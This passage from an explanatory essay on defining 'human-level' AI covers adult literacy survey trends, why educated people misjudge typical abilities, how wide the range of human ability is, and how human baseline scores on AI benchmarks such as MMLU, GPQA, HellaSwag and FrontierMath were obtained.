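| | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

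The survey changed between rounds. About a quarter of people took the earlier tests on paper, while everyone used a tablet in 2023. The newer questions also include more websites and interactive tools. Many questions appeared in both rounds, which lets the OECD link the two scales and allow for some of the uncertainty. A small change in one country's scores could still partly reflect the new format.

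Population change accounts for some of the decline. Older people and immigrants tend to score lower, and both groups have grown in many countries. The share of adults with low skills fell significantly in only two countries, but after the OECD adjusted for age, sex and migration, it fell in seven. The adjustment doesn't remove the decline everywhere. In Austria, for example, the share with low skills rose by about ten percentage points before the adjustment and about six after it.

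Much of the fall was among the weakest readers. In most countries, the bottom 10% did worse than their predecessors, and in 17 countries the gap between them and the top 10% widened. The median adult's score may therefore have fallen less than the average. Even so, anyone who uses the "typical adult" as a fixed target for AI should say which year's adults they mean.

### Why people misjudge the typical adult

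The usual explanation for why educated people overestimate others is the curse of knowledge, which means that once you know something, it is hard to imagine not knowing it. For her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table. They expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. A programmer who finds a spreadsheet formula obvious may similarly overestimate how many people would understand it.

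Graduates tend to study, work and live with other graduates, which probably adds to the problem. The OECD found that adults with a university degree or similar qualification scored 33 points higher in literacy than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who didn't finish it.

A researcher who knows mostly graduates could judge their literacy accurately and still place the typical adult a level too high. Suppose that 40% of adults in her country are graduates, but 90% of the people she knows are. Even if all the non-graduates had finished secondary school, her acquaintances' average literacy score would be about 17 points above the national average. If the national average were 260, which is in Level 2, theirs would be about 277, which is just inside Level 3.

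*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Justin Kruger and David Dunning, 1999) found a similar mistake among its strongest scorers. They had a good idea of how many questions they had answered correctly, but they underestimated their rank because they assumed that others had done well too. After marking a few of their peers' tests, they raised their estimates of their rank. The study is famous for its weakest scorers, who thought they were above average.

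Critics attribute much of the pattern to statistical artefacts, since people with extreme scores tend to guess closer to the middle. The change after marking is harder to explain that way. The participants were students at Cornell, a selective university, judging other Cornell students, so the study doesn't measure how far they would have misjudged the general public.

Frederick's data complicate the idea that knowledge is the main reason people overestimate others. He asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had solved it guessed 62%, and those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%. Both guesses were far too high. The second group probably saw nothing difficult about the question, whereas people who solved it had often first noticed that 10 cents was wrong. Knowing the answer can therefore make someone a better judge of how others will do, at least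 when finding it involves resisting a tempting mistake.

There is good evidence that people misjudge what others can do, and there are plausible reasons to expect educated people to overestimate the typical adult. Few studies have examined whether AI researchers do this. An easy test would be to show researchers the recycling website and the texts about desk pedalling, ask what share of adults would answer each question correctly, and compare their guesses with the survey's results.

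## How wide the range of human ability is

Adults in the OECD's survey range from people who can understand only single sentences to people who can compare the views of several writers. That range looks wide, but it might be narrow on a scale that also included animals and possible future machines. If it is narrow, it hardly matters whether "human-level" means the level of a typical adult, a skilled worker or an expert, because an AI system that caught up with one would soon pass the others.

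### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range of human intelligence is tiny. He argued that because we deal socially only with other humans, we picture a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, and the two people close together. Most of its length is room for machines that don't exist yet.

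Yudkowsky's evidence was that human brains are so alike. The village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, and Yudkowsky thought any differences between the two were minor compared with the difference between either and a chimpanzee's. Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and disagreed, saying Einstein should be "way off on the right".

In his review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom predicted that it would take many years of hard work to bring AI to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he said, referring to a leading theoretical physicist.

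Bostrom also compared Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor. That is too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery, so fairly minor changes must have produced the human mind. This is a good reason to think small changes to a mind can have enormous effects, but it weakens the argument from similar brains. If Kanzi and Witten can differ so much with such similar brains, the even smaller differences between two people's brains might matter a lot too.

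The diagram also makes it easy to confuse how far machines could eventually go with how quickly they will get from the village idiot to Einstein. The range of human ability could be small compared with what machines might eventually reach and still take them a long time to cross. Some researchers also doubt that machines could go so far beyond Einstein. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that also limits human intelligence.

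### Deutsch's argument that anyone can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that nearly everyone can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He also thinks that no machine could understand more. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
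2. Physical differences between minds therefore come down to speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.
3. The other differences are in software, such as knowledge and ways of thinking, which a person can acquire.

Deutsch makes an exception for brain damage. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem so common couldn't be physical. He compared these adults with Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and so quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

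Patel's best objection was that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. That would be surprising if IQ depended mainly on culture and choices. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. This is possible, but unrelated parents would have to respond to the trait reliably while researchers kept missing it, and Deutsch could only guess at what it was.

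Another problem is that a person with unlimited paper and time could follow a procedure correctly and still not understand the result. Readers on LessWrong raised this in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One wrote that they could have learned to carry out the steps of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why they were doing it.

Even if Deutsch is right, people still differ in the ways that tests and employers measure. Suppose two people could both come to understand quantum computing, but one would need two years and the other two hundred. They are equally capable in principle, but an employer would only have reason to hire the first. Deutsch's argument is most relevant to Altman's version of the typical-adult standard, which depends on what a median person could learn, but Altman would still have to say how long that person has to learn it.

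### How long machines took to cross the range

If the gap between a poor performer and a champion is small, machines should cross it quickly. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, checked this against the historical record in *The range of human intelligence*. The paper starts with large gaps in what people achieve. In one Putnam contest, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The paper then turns to the history of AI, including a draughts program that could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952.

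The group later studied other tasks. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) covered the board game Go, and Korzekwa (2020) covered the strategy video game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covered a test in which a system gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project with guidance from Korzekwa, added a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

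| Task | Lower human level | Upper human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Best player in the world, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, late 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
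| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Korzekwa got the starting date for StarCraft from private conversations with people who write programs for the game, and the end date is when a program beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. On ImageNet, the untrained level is the median score of five people, the researchers and a few friends, and the trained level is the score of one person who had practised. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* sets the levels differently and gets four years instead of three. Still, errors of a few years wouldn't remove the contrast between ImageNet and the games.

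Go and image recognition differ just as clearly when we compare the time machines took to reach the human range with the time they took to cross it. Go programs took less than 19 years to reach beginner level and then more than 30 to reach the level of the best players. Image classifiers took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only 3 more to match a trained one. Yudkowsky's diagram fits image recognition fairly well but fits Go badly.

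The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a reason for the wide range of human ability in chess in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Brains may be so specialised for tasks like moving through trees that they can play chess only in a roundabout way. He imagines a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. If beginners play chess like this, they are close to the worst possible player, and the human range covers almost everything from there to the champion. By contrast, nearly everyone is good at recognising objects, so the human range for that task is narrow.

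Alexander noticed that driving doesn't fit. It relies on seeing and moving, which brains do well, but it seemed to him in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst drivers and the best. Waymo's results suggest that its cars became safer than the average driver several years later.

The number of years also depends on the methods people used. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain length. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions, so exponential growth in computer speed produced only a steady increase in how far ahead programs could look, as one of Alexander's readers pointed out. The forty years that chess programs took to cross the human range may therefore reflect an inefficient method as much as a wide range. In Go, better methods arrived late, and the final progress was quick. In September 2015 no program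 had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the world champion Lee Sedol.

### Why similar brains can differ so much

Grace had already explained how nearly identical brains could perform so differently in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A hobbyist building his own car expects that once it can keep up with the slowest rocket car, it will soon match the fastest, because the rocket cars are so similar. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because the hard work of designing a fast car is already done. The hobbyist would still have to invent that design, which might take two centuries.

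Less able people may have the same basic brain design as more able people, but with more faults. Each generation brings new mutations, and a random change to something as complicated as a brain is more likely to harm it than improve it. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but slowly.

Suppose every child has one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and selection removes 1% of such mutations in each generation. The average number per person will rise until it reaches 100, when the 1% removed equals the one added. By chance, some people will have 80 and others 120, and those with fewer will tend to think better.

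How widely people differ then depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, not on how hard it is to design a better brain. We would expect wide variation among people whether designing one is hard or easy, so the similarity of their brains doesn't show that AI will pass through the human range quickly. Grace allows for an exception if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing an improvement.

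Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly, but AI Impacts has to rely on the historical record for a reason to expect a slow crossing.

Alexander thought mutations didn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He wondered whether that impression was wrong, and imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10 points, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained 10 points a year would match the chimpanzee after two years and the village idiot after five, but would need another fifteen to match Einstein.

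Alexander made these numbers up, and he found the idea hard to believe himself. But Yudkowsky's diagram has no measurements behind it either.

### Why nobody is twice as intelligent as anyone else

IQ scores don't measure how far apart people's abilities are. The most intelligent person among ten billion would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 196. That is less than twice the average score of 100, but it doesn't follow that this person is less than twice as intelligent as the average person.

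That conclusion depends on where test publishers put the average. If they had set it at 1,000 and kept the standard deviation at 15, the same genius would score 1,096, or about 10% above average. Some subtests have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which would make the genius nearly three times as intelligent as the average person. Likewise, a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. To say that one thing is twice another, we need a scale on which zero means none, such as length or time.

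A count of neurons does have a true zero, and tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, used one to compare people with language models. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people with a standard deviation of up to 17% of the average. Brain volume, which roughly tracks the number of neurons, accounts for perhaps 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. For neurons to account for all of it, their standard deviation would have to be 1/√0.05, or about 4.5, times as large, which is 76%. An extreme genius, 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, would then have this many times the average number of "effective neurons":

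1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 5.9

A language model with six times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 36 times as much computation to train well. By tickybob's estimate, that is slightly less than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The estimate is explicitly a toy model, and its formula gives a negative number of effective neurons to anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, or about 9% of people. One reader suggested that the ingredients of intelligence might multiply instead of adding up. With the same 76% spread, the genius would then have about 80 times as many effective neurons as the median person, instead of 6 times as many. We can't use IQ scores to tell which version is right, because test publishers scale them to a bell curve in either case.

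In his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*, David Wechsler, who later devised the IQ test that bears his name, used physical measurements to study how widely people differ. According to Stephenson's review of the book, he searched about ninety large studies for traits and skills measured in units such as centimetres and seconds. For each one, he imagined lining up a thousand people in order and divided the 999th person's measurement by the 2nd person's.

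| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded from these small ratios that people differ less than we usually believe. He also listed a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but it isn't comparable to the ratios for height and weight. IQ was still based on mental age at the time, and a year of mental age isn't a fixed unit.

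Wechsler left out the highest and lowest person in every thousand so that freak cases wouldn't distort the results. This is sensible for height, but for intellect it excludes people like Einstein. In a country of 50 million adults, 50,000 would be above the cut-off, including nearly everyone people think of as a genius. Wechsler's ratios also don't show how far people could improve. As Turkheimer points out in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now.

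Stephenson accepted the ratios for physical traits but doubted that mental ones were so small. On an intelligence test for entrants to University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought a longer test and a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds. Each question had a time limit, so a slow thinker might run out of time on almost all of them. Someone who needs twice as long as the best candidates could therefore score far less than half as much, which makes the ratio larger when we count correct answers than when we measure time.

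### How small differences become large ones

Chess has a scale that predicts results. Players have an Elo rating, which goes up when they win and down when they lose, and AI Impacts puts the human range at about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for the world champion. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player who is D points behind has an expected score per game of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

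A player who is 400 points behind can expect about one point in every 11 games. A beginner is 2,000 points behind the champion, so can expect one point in every 100,001 games. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has tested it over that many games, but the gap is clearly enormous. The champion's rating is 3.5 times the beginner's, but that doesn't make the champion 3.5 times as good. Elo has no true zero either, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

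A small advantage on each move can produce a large gap in results. Suppose one player avoids serious mistakes on 99.5% of moves and another on 90%. Over 40 moves, the stronger player has an 82% chance of making no serious mistakes, while the weaker player has a 1.5% chance.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, used similar reasoning to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some publish at least fifty times as fast as others. He proposed that publishing depends on about eight factors, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up well. A scientist who fails completely at any one of them publishes nothing, so he multiplied the factors together. Someone who is 50% better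 than a colleague on all eight would then publish about 25 times as much:

1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

If the factors added up instead of multiplying, the same scientist would publish only 1.5 times as much. When they multiply, a 63% advantage on each is enough for a fiftyfold gap.

Few people are much better at everything. If one scientist in ten had the 50% advantage on any given factor, and the factors were unrelated, only one in 100 million would have it on all eight. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so such people are less rare than that. The number of papers a scientist publishes also depends partly on seniority, funding and whose name goes on the work, so not all of the fiftyfold gap comes from ability.

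Shockley's model shows how Wechsler's small ratios and AI Impacts' large gaps in output could both be right. Wechsler thought a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this difference leads to vastly greater achievements. The same arithmetic applies to machines. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step task without a mistake about 13% of the time. If its per-step reliability rises to 99.9%, it will succeed about 82% of the time. People who see only the finished work might think the system had suddenly become far more intelligent.

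### What language models have added

Language models have passed through the human range on technical tests much faster than programs did in Go or draughts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that they took about three years to get from the level of average humans to that of domain experts. That is much slower than Bostrom's "few moments", but closer to it than to the forty years draughts took. Bostrom was also right that progress wouldn't stop at the human level. Models have kept improving on mathematics problems that are far too hard for most mathematicians.

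Grace was also right in 2015 to reject the idea that AI would become superhuman without first spending "years being employable but cognitively limited". For a few years after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, language models were useful in many jobs but made mistakes that few competent workers would make.

AI systems' abilities also haven't all moved through the human range at the same time. The best forecasting systems have caught up with superforecasters, while most of the models Nguyen and colleagues tested for common sense scored below the human median. Alexander suggested in 2017 that a machine might seem human-level because it was far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where to put Einstein, but both put all minds on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence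 and rejects it, and the uneven results are good evidence against it.

The three-year crossing doesn't show how wide the human range is, because developers were also spending far more on computing than the small teams who wrote early Go programs, and may have made just as much progress in less time. Much of the early progress came from making a similar design bigger. GPT-3, for example, was largely GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. When one of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design, she doubted it, but in this case they did.

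On technical exams, then, measuring AI against experts instead of average people delays the date of "human-level" AI by only about three years. Those years mattered to anyone who relied on a chatbot for legal or medical advice in 2023, when it might have known more than a typical adult but much less than a lawyer or doctor. For abilities on which models are still between the weakest and strongest people, whether they count as human-level depends on which people they are compared with.

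## Where the human scores on AI benchmarks come from

When a company announces that its model beat "human performance" on a benchmark, the human score may come from a large group of online workers, or from one student who spent an hour on twenty questions. The researchers who build a benchmark usually also choose the people who take it, and they often just want to show that people can solve the questions, which takes only a few volunteers. The score becomes misleading when others quote it as the level of people in general.

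### The people behind four well-known tests

People often quote human scores on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and on three other tests, MATH, GPQA and HellaSwag. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests common sense by asking which of four endings best continues a short description. For example, after a woman sits down at a piano, she will probably put her fingers on the keys.

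| Test | Who took it | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Nobody (an estimate for experts) | 89.8% |
| MATH | One doctoral student in computer science | 40% |
| MATH | One winner of three olympiad gold medals | 90% |
| GPQA | People with, or studying for, a doctorate in the field | 65% |
| GPQA | People with, or studying for, a doctorate in another field | 34% |
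| HellaSwag | Five crowd workers voting on each question | 95.6% |

Models have since matched or passed all of these scores. The scores are still worth examining because many claims about when AI reached human level depend on them.

The expert score on MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate and partly guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores on the real exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. There may be no one who could score 89.8% on the whole test, because that person would have to outperform almost all medical candidates and do about as well in law, physics and dozens of other subjects.

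The two MATH scores come from a group of six university students, who each had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right, for a median of 14.5, or about 72%. The introduction to the MATH paper includes only the lowest score, from a student who didn't like mathematics, and one of the two highest.

Twenty problems are also too few for a precise result. A student who gets 8 out of 20 could plausibly score anywhere from about 22% to 61% on the full test. The medallist's only mistakes were in arithmetic, so the ban on calculators may explain the whole gap between 90% and a perfect score. None of the six was a typical adult, who may well have forgotten most school algebra. We can't tell from these data whether the median adult would score above or below the 6.9% of the best model in the paper.

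GPQA is more informative because its two groups had similar levels of education. People answering outside their field could search the internet and spent over half an hour on each question on average, but they scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A doctorate in one science apparently helps little with hard questions in another, so calling a model "PhD-level" means little without naming the subject.

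The experts' score on GPQA depends on which questions are counted. It rises from 65% to 74% without the questions that the experts later judged to be flawed. Companies now usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. These were chosen partly based on the same people's answers, favouring questions that the experts got right and most outsiders got wrong.

This selection distorts both human scores. The outsiders got 21.9% on Diamond, according to figures collected in General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. They did worse than guessing because their wrong answers had helped decide which questions were included. The experts got 81.2%, but a new group of doctoral-level experts recruited by OpenAI got 69.7%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but we would expect a lower score from people who had no influence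 on the choice of questions.

A model that scored 75% on Diamond would therefore be above one group of experts and below the other. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives scores of 65% and 34% for the 198 Diamond questions, but those scores come from the full set of 448. None of this affects the ranking of the latest models. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%.

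The human score on HellaSwag is high partly because Zellers and colleagues removed questions that people found hard. Each question mixes the right ending with wrong ones written by a language model. At first, crowd workers chose the right ending for 60% of the questions based on video captions. Over several rounds, the researchers replaced wrong endings that workers had rated as realistic, then kept the questions on which workers agreed most. This raised accuracy on the video questions to 94%.

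They had a good reason to filter the questions for agreement, since an ending that most people find plausible isn't really wrong. But the resulting human score describes how people do on questions chosen for being clear to people. Nguyen and colleagues did not filter this way, and they found that people disagree about many "obvious" statements, which gives a less flattering picture of human common sense.

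### Five people against one

The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag is a pooled baseline, meaning that it combines several people's answers. Five crowd workers answered each question, and the researchers counted the answer that most of them chose. As far as we know, no individual scored 95.6%. A pooled baseline can be far higher than the score of a typical member of the group.

Suppose each of five people has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

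10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five people are right. A more generous rule counts a question as solved if anyone solves it. The chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so under this rule the group scores about 99.8%.

| Each person alone | At least three of five are right | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|
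| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring three correct answers out of five lowers the score of a group whose members are usually wrong. If one correct answer is enough, people who each fail most questions score as a group that solves nearly all of them. This rule assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the five. Doctors who disagree about a diagnosis don't have the answer key that a benchmark's marker uses.

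In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes, so pooling helps less than this. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 100 questions from HellaSwag's predecessor. One crowd worker got 82.8% right, and a majority vote of five got 88.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 96% of the time. Zellers, who helped design the test, also answered the questions as the "expert" and got 85%, less than the five-worker vote.

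The gain can be larger when only a couple of panel members need to solve a task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists scores of 77% for crowd workers and 98% for a panel on the first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test.

Developers can pool a model's answers as well. They may have it generate many solutions and pick the one it rates highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution. If a model gets 32 attempts at a problem and each student gets one, the model's higher score may be due to the extra attempts.

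Some researchers deliberately give people the advantage. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models and experts design AI experiments and learn from the results. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and counted only the best expert attempt per task, but averaged the models' results over six runs. They also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand.

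The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, still outperformed the experts, who needed about 2.3 times as much computing time for their experiments to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Beating the best of two or three specialists is stronger evidence than beating the average one, but it doesn't show that the model would beat the best researcher in the field, since the best of a small group may not be exceptional.

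### The FrontierMath contest

When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested people on FrontierMath in 2025, it had to choose between average and pooled scores. The benchmark then had 300 questions, ranging from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Epoch AI invited about 40 people to a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some were outstanding mathematics undergraduates, and others were specialists who had a doctorate or were studying for one. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000.

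| | Share of the 23 questions solved |
|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% |
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model | 22% |
| Strongest team | 26% |
| All teams pooled (at least one team solved it) | 35% |

The model beat the average team but not the pooled score, and the differences are small. The model solved five questions, the average team solved between four and five, and the strongest team solved six. The model solved no question that every team had missed.

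The eight teams tended to solve the same questions. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each question, they would have solved about 81% of the questions between them (1 − 0.81⁸), but they actually solved only 35%.

Epoch AI thought neither human score was quite fair. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled score is too high because it gives people eight attempts at each question and the model one. Epoch AI therefore put human performance in the contest at 20 to 30%.

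The contest result couldn't be applied directly to the whole benchmark, because research-level questions made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match FrontierMath, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. It gave 30 to 50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark. But the same adjustment implied a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium, nearly double the 19% it had actually got on the full benchmark, so the human scores may be inflated too.

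More time might have helped the people. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions, or less than 12 minutes per question unless its members divided the questions among themselves. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per question.

The contest is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the contest.

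### A glimpse or a long look

Human scores can also change a lot when the questions stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks with questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Of these papers, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without reporting how many people took the test. One paper mentioned a time limit and one mentioned the screen resolution. The original researchers may have tested people carefully, but readers can't check.

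To find out how much these details matter, Kang and colleagues ran 35,136 trials with 153 people, using 960 benchmark questions from ten sets. They showed each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for people to move their eyes around it, or for as long as the person wanted. Some people saw the question before the image and others only afterwards. Most trials offered two answers, so guessing would score 50% on those.

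| | Question after the image | Question before and after the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80-millisecond glimpse | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

People's scores differed by 14 percentage points between the best and worst conditions overall, and by 24 on one benchmark. Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat people who had glimpsed the image without knowing the question, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time.

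The 14-point range probably exaggerates how much published scores vary for this reason, since researchers are unlikely to use an 80-millisecond glimpse to set the human level. But even with unlimited time, people scored five points higher when they saw the question first. A researcher could reasonably choose either order and not think it worth mentioning.

The published scores for two of the benchmarks were much higher than anything Kang and colleagues measured. People reportedly scored 98.95% on V*, which asks about small details in large images. In the new experiment, participants scored 60.6% at best, although each question had only two possible answers. The images were no more than 6.7 inches wide and participants couldn't zoom in, so they may have been unable to see the details. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of the most common type answered correctly, but no more than two in five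 people did under any condition.

A model that beats people on V* under these conditions may do so only because it receives the image in more detail. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display. As a general standard, they suggest showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since models usually receive the question and the image together.

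The number of answer choices made an even bigger difference. Kang and colleagues restored all the original choices, up to five per question, for a subset of the questions. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition. Some of the drop came from guesses being less likely to be right, but it would still be badly wrong to compare people choosing between two answers with models choosing among five.

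### One scale for people and models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's claim that models passed domain experts in 2025 comes from a single scale built from many benchmarks. The lab started with a method developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which uses models' scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model gets a high capability estimate if it does well on benchmarks where most models score poorly. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test.

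The lab added groups of people to the calculation as if each group were another model. For example, crowd workers who scored 34.5% on MMLU counted as a weak model with that score. The lab then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the leading models over time to estimate when they passed each group.

| Group | Who is in it | Capability | When leading models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
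| Average humans | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | Doctoral-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | Experts whose results researchers combined | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performers | The very best individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

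These dates are less exact than they look because, as the lab points out, most of the groups have only two to four scores behind them. The top performers have two, the best player's 90% on GeoBench (a geography test) and the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH. The top of the human scale therefore depends partly on 18 questions that the medallist answered correctly in an hour without a calculator.

The lab also treats that score as a result on the hardest level of MATH, but the medallist's 20 problems were a random sample from every level. The same is true of the doctoral student's 40%, which counts towards the skilled generalists. Both might have done worse on the hardest problems alone, so their groups may be too high on the scale.

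The committees' position rests on equally odd evidence. One of their two scores is the 35% from the FrontierMath contest, which counts a question as solved if any of the eight teams solved it, whereas a real committee would have to agree on one answer. The other, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is how often experts agreed with one another. Experts can agree on a wrong answer or disagree when both have a point, so a rate of agreement isn't the same as a score.

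When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the scale wrongly ranked average people above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The main results avoid this error because they leave out eight tests, such as HellaSwag, that were easy for people and hard for AI.

This happened because researchers had given different tests to different people. Crowd workers mostly took common-sense tests. Early models did badly on these tests, so the method rated the tests as difficult and gave crowd workers a lot of credit for their high scores. Skilled generalists mostly took hard science tests such as GPQA, and did badly. Physicists who failed the chemistry questions, for example, were not given HellaSwag, a common-sense test of sentence completion, so they got no credit for common sense they surely have.

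The lab checked this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores. Wherever average people had scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people. This supports the explanation, though the result depends on scores the lab assumed. Average people still ranked higher than they should have, probably because they had no scores on the hardest tests.

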